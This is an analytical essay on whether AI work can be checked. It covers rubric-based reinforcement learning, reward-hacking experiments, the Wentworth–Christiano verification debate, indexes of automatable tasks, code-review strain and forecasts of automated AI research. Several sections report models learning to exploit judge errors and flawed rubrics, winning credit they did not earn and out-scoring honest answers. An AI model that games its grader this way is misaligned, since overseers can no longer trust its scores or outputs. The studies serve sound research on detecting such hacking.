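| Lists signs that call for emergency care | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Explains that doctors usually prescribe antibiotics | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Suggests drinking fluids | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids suggesting leftover antibiotics | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer meets criteria with a total weight of 3.9 out of 4.9, so the reward is 0.80. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, this score can distinguish a fairly good answer from a slightly better one, so the model can still learn when no attempt is perfect. Adding a sentence about drinking fluids would raise the reward to 0.86. Adding a dangerously wrong dose of painkiller would leave it at 0.80, because no criterion covers painkillers.

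Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weighted marks for each criterion. Compared with using a judge that marked from 1 to 10 without a rubric, this raised the trained model's scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench (5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (a multiple-choice science test).

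In a follow-up experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it:

| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

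Machine-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, which saves the expense of having people write them, provided that someone has already written a good answer to each question. A single list of general criteria for all questions, such as "the response is concise", worked less well. Rubrics also helped judging models agree with doctors' choices, especially the smallest models.

Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, both to train their models and to score them on HealthBench. A model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would therefore also have scored higher on the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence of improvement, because that multiple-choice test has an answer key, but it is also much smaller.

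### Learning the judge's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of such a gain is real. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, and trained it further on medical and science questions, with a judge model grading its answers against rubrics. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which agreed with stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science ones. Others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% of both but costs substantially more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

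Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. The model had learned to get credit for these rejected criteria without meeting them.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% at first, 65% by the end |
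| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to satisfy that judge. The true figures may be higher, because a point counted as unearned only if the whole panel rejected it. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had much the same problem in medicine.

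On HealthBench, which played no part in the training, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of these false credits into three types of roughly equal size. Applied to the patient with the fever, they would look like this:

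- The criterion demands two things and the answer supplies one. It tells her to see a doctor the same day but doesn't explain why, and the judge credits both.
- The judge fills in something the answer never said, such as a warning about pregnancy that a doctor might infer from the context.
- The answer is on the right topic but makes the wrong claim. It discusses infections of the bladder when the criterion asks for the kidney.

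GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, but both made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. This is a reason to expect fewer problems from better judges, though probably still some.

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score gave no warning because it kept rising almost to the end.

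The panel also consists of language models, so it might be wrong where the training judge is right. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known fault to an ordinary judge. They gave a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself, so they knew which points were undeserved. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%. Training with the bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1%.

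The model learned to exploit the planted fault in six of eight combinations of task and fault, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to do so sooner when the irrelevant feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because training that reinforced good answers then reinforced the feature too. In the other two combinations, the model may only have needed more training. A short trial with no hacking is therefore weak evidence that a long run will have none.

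### Criteria for what to include, few for what to leave out

Even a perfect judge would have given our invented answer full credit for everything except pregnancy and fluids, whatever it said about painkillers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this weakness in the rubric mattered even in the medical run with the strong judge. Their panel of three models compared answers from before and after the rubric training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

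On a seven-point scale, again without the rubric, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less correct, 1.10 less relevant, 2.91 less concise and a full point worse overall. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one roughly halved the drop in overall score in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But even in science, where the trained model did best, the panel preferred it to the original only 37.6% of the time.

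The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding something or being factually right. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer, with more factual claims and more false ones. At the same error rate, an answer with twice as many claims will have twice as many errors.

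This is a correlation, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. The panel may also just dislike long answers, since conciseness fell furthest. But the explanation makes sense, because an expert can list what a good answer must mention but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad answer might say. Doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria by hand, and 76% of their weight also rewards including things. That may be why the model with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench while the panel, judging without a rubric, thought it had got worse.

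### Changing the rubric, and attacking it

If a model exploits a rubric because the criteria never change, a developer can keep changing them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. An answer that depends on one trick, such as always ending with advice to drink fluids, gets an erratic reward, while the reward for an answer that is good in many ways hardly changes. The method needs one changed line of code and no extra judging. When several criteria repeat the same demand, random removal usually leaves at least one of them in place. At a removal rate of 50%, for example, three copies of a criterion all disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a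 group, which worked better.

They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. For their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's scores on research questions went like this:

| Training | Best score | Score at step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric every time | 67.5% | About 46% |
| Half the criteria removed each time | 69.8% | About 53% |

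Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. On medical questions the benefit was at most three points. A developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the peak, around step 200, would have had a much better model than one who used dropout for all 600 steps. It is hard to know when to stop, because late in the run the training judge gave both models about 95% on the training questions. Occasional checks by an expensive judge would reveal the peak, and Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign might too.

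Another approach is to look for faults in the rubrics before training starts. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks in which the evidence supplied can't support the conclusion requested, so an honest answer has to say so. One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, using documents that contained no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave 30 of 100 points for stating a percentage without hedging and 20 more if the percentage was 0.0%, which treated a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

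Across 150 such tasks, an attacking model wrote a dishonest answer that scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. Claude Opus 5's rubrics had the lowest rate, but Claude Opus 5 was also the attacker and made the final check on whether an answer was dishonest. The rate depended heavily on that check. For one set of 45 rubrics, three versions of the check gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% on the same answers and scores.

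When Qin and colleagues instead used rubrics based on their own notes about what the evidence could support, the attacks failed on all 45 of the hardest tasks. So rubrics can be robust, but someone first had to work out the honest answer to each question, and in much judgement work that takes the most effort. A model trained on rubrics like the one about ivermectin would learn to make up a number, for the same reason that a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards learns to guess.

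### Answer keys, simulations and waiting

Besides using a judging model, developers can rewrite open-ended material as questions with short, settled answers. General-Reasoner was trained on about 230,000 such questions from many fields. Its training took about 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), compared with 20 to 27 for each of Yin and colleagues' runs. It scored higher on graduate-level science questions than the models Yin and colleagues trained on maths, but no higher on conversation. For the market-entry decision, an answer key could cover tariffs, market size and employment law, but not the recommendation, because nobody has a settled answer for it.

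Checking an answer against a key isn't always mechanical either. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a small model often has to judge whether it matches. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes too. The first mistake it exploits tends to involve a kind of wrong answer that it already gives often and that the judge often accepts.

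Simulations give results quickly and can be restarted as often as training requires. A model could launch the same product 10,000 times in a simulated Brazil, with imaginary customers and rivals, which would meet all of Karpathy's conditions for practice. The difficulty is making the simulation accurate. If its customers care a little too much about price, the model will learn strategies that rely on this error, just as it learns to exploit a judging model's weaknesses. Simulations work best where people already know the rules, as in chess or much of engineering. Someone has to compare a simulated market with real launches to find out whether it resembles the real one.

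Waiting for those launches gives the most trustworthy measure but is by far the slowest method. Suppose firms that follow one adviser succeed 60% of the time and firms that follow another succeed 50% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level would require about 385 launches for each adviser. Those launches would take years and cost other people a great deal of money, and they would yield only one comparison, while RL requires thousands. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months, so the model that gave the advice would be obsolete before the results came in.

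Training on old decisions whose outcomes are known would avoid the wait for results. But the model may have already seen those outcomes in its earlier training data, and the records show only what happened under the option each firm chose. Early sales figures arrive sooner than long-run profit, but a model trained on them would learn to recommend whatever sells well in the first quarter.

Each of these methods suits some parts of a job better than others. I suspect the most useful training for a consultant's work would combine them. Answer keys would check the facts, simulation the pricing and a judging model the writing, but the decision would still have the weakest check.

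### Is judging easier than doing?

Most of these substitutes assume that a judge can recognise good work more easily than produce it. This is true of sudokus, but the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that it is not true in general. He traced the common intuition that it is to NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are, roughly, easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that checking is easier than solving within that class, but since the class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, this doesn't show that the same holds for other problems.

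His counterexample was a program that eventually stops running, which is easy to write. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote early work on training language models with human feedback, replied that people's intuition comes from ordinary life, where reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought that Wentworth's example depended on borderline cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you may be unable to tell whether it qualifies, but you can ask for a taller one. Similarly, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

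A judge can send back bad work only after noticing something wrong with it, and Wentworth replied that somebody may be trying to hide the problems. He argued that reviewing looks easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. He also thought that everyday experience gives a biased sample of how hard it is to judge work, because people mostly outsource tasks whose results they can check.

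Christiano pointed out that nobody would dare to write papers under such a rule either. He argued that delegating work requires only a reasonable chance of catching a serious problem. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a hole once somebody points it out. One AI could therefore search for faults in another's work, and people would only have to check the faults it reported. In entries he looked at from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, he found that laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once they knew where it was.

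Wentworth replied that flaws people can't recognise would rarely come to anyone's attention, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano thought one could look for intermediate cases, where an expert needs ten or a hundred hours to recognise a flaw. Another commenter objected that finding and fixing one fault after another never shows that no faults remain, which I think is the more practical difficulty.

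The rubric experiments partly support both sides. Training acted like Wentworth's adversary. Nobody told the models to deceive GPT-4o-mini, but the reward favoured whatever it accepted, and its errors made up a growing share of what the models learned. However, stronger judges could detect those errors and, when they judged without the rubric, the faults it had missed. That is encouraging as long as a stronger judge is available, but a company training the best model in the world doesn't have one.

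Even when checking work is easier than doing it, checking can still be hard. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that he and Christiano really disagreed about whether checking is easy in general, with Christiano believing it is. If it were, people could delegate almost anything, including research on making AI safe. In the Brazilian decision, judging the consultant's report may well take less skill than writing it, but still more than anyone at the firm has.

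Christiano's remedy is also weaker there. Someone can settle a dispute about a security hole by breaking into the system, but the firm can settle a dispute about whether a rival will cut its prices in São Paulo only after entering the market.

Suppose half of such reports contain a serious flaw, and an AI critic finds it in 80% of those cases. If the client recognises every valid criticism and never accepts an invalid one, 17% of the reports that survive are flawed. If the client recognises only half of the valid criticisms, 38% are flawed. If the client can't tell good criticism from bad, the figure is still 50%. Training makes this worse over time, because a model rewarded for getting reports past the client will increasingly produce flaws the client doesn't recognise.

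## How much paid work can be checked?

The economic effect of fast progress on checkable tasks would depend on how much of paid work they make up. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied this question in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* using O*NET, a database that divides 894 US occupations into 17,951 tasks. For each task, they asked how feasible it would be to build an environment for training a language model to do it with reinforcement learning.

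### The RL Feasibility Index

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the scoring. It first decided whether a task needs a human body. In 43.9% of cases it did, and those tasks scored zero, because the index covers only training that takes place in software. The model gave each of the other tasks a mark from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
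| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Copying the setting digitally costs almost nothing | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Detailed signals arrive at every step | 5.9 |
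| Tool access | Software can do the task without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
| Output | The task ends in a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

The index for a task is then

(average of the eight marks − 1) / 9 × 100

which runs from 0 for straight ones to 100 for straight tens. The marks depend on the job as well as the task. Preparing reports scores high for a statistical assistant, who formats tables, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh what different people want.

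Tasks that don't need a body average 52. When tasks that do need one are included, at zero, the average occupation scores 29. Computing and mathematical jobs have the highest average of any group, at 56, followed by office support at 53 and business and finance at 50, while construction scores 8. Data entry keyers have the highest score of any single occupation, at 76. By seniority, mid-level staff are more exposed (43) than beginners (37), and executives are the least exposed (34). Verification has the second-lowest average mark, so the lack of a good check is a common obstacle to training. By this scoring, the variety of the work is a bigger obstacle, with the lowest average mark.

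The ranking differs in places from an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), which rates tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the earlier index and high on the new one, because their work involves little text but has outcomes that instruments can measure. Musicians and chief executives score high on the earlier index and low on the new one.

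### Why there is no single percentage

A score of 76 doesn't mean that 76% of a data entry keyer's work can be checked. To get a share of checkable work from graded marks, someone has to choose the mark at which a task starts to count as checkable. Using the verification marks alone, a quarter of the non-physical tasks got 7 or more, half got 5 or more, and three quarters got 3 or more. As a share of all the tasks, physical ones included, that gives:

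| Lowest verification mark that counts | Checkable share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| 7 | at least 14% |
| 5 | at least 28% |
| 3 | at least 42% |

The data can't show which threshold is right. These are also shares of task descriptions, not of hours or wages, so a task done by a thousand people counts as much as one done by a million.

The scores are also open to doubt. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97. The choice of model therefore hardly affects the ranking of jobs, but it does affect the level of the scores, since GLM-5.3 gave non-physical tasks an average of 60 instead of 52. All three models followed the same instructions, so they could also share the same mistakes. The human ratings in the earlier index correlate with the new index at 0.85 across all tasks, but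 at −0.10 when physical tasks are excluded, so nearly all of the agreement was about which work is physical. The two indexes measure different things, and a low correlation doesn't prove either wrong, but it means that no human rating yet supports the new index for office work. Nor has anyone compared the new index with the jobs that firms actually automate, which its creators name as a next step.

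A plain average is harder to defend. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink justify equal weights by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no better for RL than one with the opposite problem. But that is a good argument against averaging, because it implies that one very low mark should make the whole score low. Under their formula, a task with the worst possible mark for verification and 7 for everything else scores 58, above the average for computing jobs. Such cases are probably rare because the marks tend to rise and fall together, though the marks may move together partly because one model gives all eight in a single answer.

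The instructions also favour judgement work. Under them, the model should treat subjective tasks as feasible for RL if someone can split them into verifiable criteria, and should allow for methods that could plausibly arrive within five years. That seems generous, given what happened to the models trained on rubrics. Psychotherapy is the paper's own example of work at the unverifiable end of the scale, yet marriage and family therapists score several points above the median occupation, probably because so many other jobs contain physical tasks that score zero.

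### Cheap to produce, expensive to verify

The index is about training. A firm that buys the finished work has a different problem, which is whether it can afford to find out if the work is any good. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around the difference. Each task in it has two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

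cost to verify = reviewer's pay × time until the outcome is known / reviewer's experience

Catalini and colleagues use "agent measurability" for the share of tasks that agents can profitably take over because automating them costs less than a person would charge. "Human measurability" is the share that people can afford to verify, meaning that a check costs less than the most anyone would pay for it. More computing power keeps lowering the cost to automate, but the cost to verify depends on experienced people, whose number grows slowly. Their number may even shrink, because juniors become experts by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

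Take the report on entering Brazil, with invented figures. A consultant would charge $40,000 for it and an agent can write it for $100, so it passes the first test easily. The outcome will take three years to show, or about 6,000 working hours, and the firm will pay at most $20,000 for a check. It could hire one of three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Pay per hour | Experience | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
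| Junior analyst | $50 | 1 | $300,000 |
| Senior partner | $300 | 10 | $180,000 |
| Famous expert | $900 | 20 | $270,000 |

None of them is affordable, and the famous expert costs more than the partner because her pay has risen faster than her experience. But the partner can check the tariff calculation inside the report for $30 if a mistake there would come to light within an hour.

Catalini and colleagues count the full 6,000 hours of waiting because the reviewer is answerable for a mistake until it shows. Nobody would really pay a partner to watch a market for that long, so the figure is closer to the price of carrying a risk than to a bill for labour. Experience has no natural unit either. The formula can be used to rank tasks by how hard they are to verify, but not to calculate what share of the economy can be checked.

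They subtract human measurability from agent measurability to get a "measurability gap", which they expect to widen. This gap can understate the share of tasks that agents can do but nobody can afford to verify. If agents can do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points, but that share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups of tasks overlap.

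In this model, firms may use AI for a job even when checking its work is expensive. A firm that skips the check saves $39,900 on the report today, while the harm from bad advice comes years later and may fall on someone else. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect competition to push firms into using unverified work, whereas people who predict that AI will spread slowly usually assume that firms will hold back.

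### Harder to learn, or impossible?

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, ask in what order machines would take over tasks if they learned from data that the work itself produces. In their model, a machine's productivity at a task is

f × (data on the task)^η

where η is between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. The factor f differs between tasks. One reason it might be low, they suggest, is that a task gives rare or sparse rewards, or is hard to verify. Suppose f is four times lower for market-entry advice than for bug fixing. If η is 0.5, the advice needs 16 times as much data to reach the same productivity, and if η is 0.25 it needs 256 times as much.

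Firms use a machine wherever it is cheaper than a person, so tasks with a high f go first. If data from one task also helps with others, a closely linked group of tasks can automate itself quickly while the rest of the economy still runs on human labour, which is at least reminiscent of coding today. The remaining tasks follow as long as firms can't easily substitute one kind of task for another, or as long as some chain of spillovers connects them all. But the last stretch is slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, which could mean, for example, 20% after ten years, 10% after twenty and 5% after forty. (This holds the stock of machines fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let it grow, the model produces explosive growth.)

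This result depends partly on the model's assumption that every task has an f above some minimum, so more data always helps. A sceptic about judgement work would say that f is practically zero for some tasks, because data from another thousand market entries, with different rivals and luck, would reveal very little about the next one. The mathematics can't show whether that is true. Farboodi and colleagues don't measure f, and they treat verifiability as only one interpretation of it.

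### When AI speeds up part of a job

Most jobs mix steps that AI can speed up with steps that it can't. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI does 60 hours' worth of it ten times faster while the other 40 hours stay as they were. The job now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so it goes 2.2 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

where a is the share of the work that AI affects and s is how much faster that share becomes. If AI did its part instantly, the other 40 hours would still be there, so the whole job can never go more than 2.5 times faster. And if the AI's output needs 14 hours of extra checking, the gain drops from 2.2 to 1.7.

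Firms can gain a great deal by reorganising, but this doesn't lift the limit of 2.2 times, which already assumes a complete reorganisation. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the MIT economist Mert Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on the later stages of software work, such as merging and releasing. In a team of ten, suppose six people write code and four review it, and writing becomes ten times faster. If everyone keeps the same role, output doesn't rise, because the four reviewers can handle only as much as before. If the team reassigns people until the two stages keep pace, it needs the equivalent of 1.3 writers and 8.7 reviewers, and output rises to 2.2 times its earlier level.

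To make the job more than 2.5 times faster, the firm has to cut the 40 hours of checking. It could have AI do the checking, or drop checks that catch few problems. Dropping half the checks would make the job 3.8 times faster. *Level Up!*, a 2026 interview study of code review, describes an extreme case in which the company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

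 Whether that is reckless depends on what the reviewers used to catch, and on whether anything else catches it now.

### Counting pull requests

Software is a good place to test these arguments because its output leaves records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

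The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that got a written human comment rose by about two thirds. People were reviewing more than before but still falling behind, and the company mostly closed the gap with AI reviewers.

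The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results seem to support dropping the checks, but both measures cover only faults that developers find soon. They also miss code that works but is hard to maintain, a common complaint among the maintainers in METR's study. He and his colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they regard the company as a favourable case. Because other things changed over the same months, their preferred estimate of AI's own contribution is an increase of about 1.5 times.

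Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said the volume of pull requests had grown, and complained of low-effort AI-written ones from newcomers. The 24 developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found AI reviewers useful, but the workload can still tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

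### From code to released software

Merging a change is only one step towards a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%.

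The 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases aren't quite comparable, because only the first includes agents that work alone. Eastwood notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for those agents, because such agents can't release software. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains after the code is written. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. In a single stage of production where code and human effort start out equally important, 180% more code with the same human effort would yield only 24% more output, and unlimited code would yield 26%. On these numbers, better coding agents would add almost nothing more until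 they also took over some of the later work.

Demand may also be a limit. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users take time to find the good ones.

This doesn't prove that checking is the bottleneck. Someone also has to decide what to build, and each release may contain more than it used to, which wouldn't show up in a count of releases. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. Still, software has better automatic checks than almost any other paid work, and even there a large increase in code has led to a much smaller increase in finished products. It would be surprising if consultancy turned a larger share of its extra output into finished work.

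### Buying work on trust

Clients have long bought advice they can't check. A patient rarely knows whether a diagnosis was right, and the firm considering Brazil couldn't have verified a human consultant's report either. Clients rely instead on the adviser's reputation, professional licences and having someone to sue. If AI advice came with the same protections, clients might not need it to be verifiable.

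Catalini and colleagues expect liability to become a product that firms sell, with the profits going to whoever can insure the result. Suppose bad advice on Brazil would cost the firm $300,000. If 5% of AI-written reports are that bad, an insurer has to charge at least $15,000 to cover one, and the client still pays far less than the consultant's $40,000. If 15% are that bad, cover costs at least $45,000 and the human is cheaper. The insurer needs to know whether the rate is 5% or 15%, though it doesn't have to check individual reports. It can learn the rate only from outcomes, which take longer to arrive than the model stays in use. Many clients may also use the same model, so one error about Brazilian tax law could lead to hundreds of claims at once.

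Reputation is easier to transfer. A well-known consultancy can let AI draft a report and have a partner sign it, and the client still gets the same name on the cover. How well this protects the client depends on how carefully the partner reads the report. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after the number of pull requests tripled.

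## Is AI research checkable enough to speed itself up?

AI research employs too few people to make up much of the paid work that can be checked, but it produces better AI. If AI systems could speed up the research by doing only the parts that a machine can check, the resulting models might be better at everything else, including work that is hard to check.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme version of this idea, in which systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development, from framing a question to testing the result, would start rapid recursive self-improvement. Sceptics often reply that hardware would hold the process back.

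### From the question to the training run

Suppose a lab wants to change how its models store what they read earlier in a long text. The work has roughly six steps, and the cost of checking them varies enormously:

| Step | Example | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Work on memory, or on cleaner training data? | Pursuing both for months and comparing the results |
| Designing the experiment | Which model sizes, and compared with what? | An expert's opinion beforehand, and the outcome of later experiments |
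| Writing the code | A fast version of the new memory | Minutes of comparison with a slow version that works correctly |
| Running the experiment | Keeping hundreds of chips busy | Seconds for a crash, far longer for a fault that makes the results slightly worse |
| Interpreting the results | Did the new memory cause the gain, or did luck? | Repeated runs and expert judgement |
| Large training run | Putting the new memory into the next flagship model | A full run, which is too expensive to repeat often |

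Choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, and interpreting the results, takes a skill called research taste. Experts often disagree when they judge the finished research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

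The large training run is hard to check for a different reason. Benchmarks give a fairly objective measure of whether the new model is better, but each check requires a whole run. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post gives the example of letting parts of a training run proceed without waiting for one another, which uses the chips more efficiently but may make the model slightly worse. Only expensive experiments can show by how much, so a model cannot practise on such decisions thousands of times.

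Greenblatt thinks that only a modest part of current AI research is both cheap to check and possible without new ideas. In that part he includes writing fast code for a precisely specified experiment, building straightforward internal tools, and improving prompts where a good, cheap benchmark exists. He is unsure whether building training environments belongs there, because it isn't easy to tell whether an environment is sound and he doesn't know how much harm a large share of flawed ones would do. Training on checkable tasks therefore depends partly on work that is hard to check, as OpenAI found when it audited its coding benchmarks.

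If AI became extremely good at only the easily checked parts of AI research, Greenblatt would expect a moderate speed-up, after which some other part of the work would limit progress.

### Why Greenblatt raised his forecast

Even so, he nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. By full automation he means that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%, and in a footnote he puts the probability of this at perhaps 26%. He gives a 30% chance to a weaker milestone, "parity", at which a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for parity is early 2031.

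The increase came partly because several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he hadn't thought AI would be able to complete such large software projects by early 2026. He took this as evidence that reinforcement learning works better than he had believed and that the systems are more capable in general. He also expected companies to train much larger models during 2026, and thought better prompts and supporting software could improve the results from existing ones.

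Another reason was how time horizons seem to grow on checkable software. A system that can find and fix its own mistakes can in principle keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. Greenblatt believes AI has already passed that point on easily checked software, earlier than he had expected.

In most of this argument, success on checkable software is taken as a sign that other abilities are coming, not as enough to automate research by itself. That inference is weaker if the success comes mainly from practice on similar checkable tasks. Greenblatt observes that taste is improving more slowly, which suggests that it does, and he lists this as evidence against short timelines. He also warns that his numbers are unstable, since they moved towards later dates in the week before he published them.

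Jack Clark is more confident. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Clark works at Anthropic, which would profit from such a system.

### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

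The interns need supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The success rates, which generally rose between January and July, therefore describe only research tasks with a clear outcome.

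OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits the idea that agents do the checkable parts of research. However, a plan takes far fewer words than a program, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

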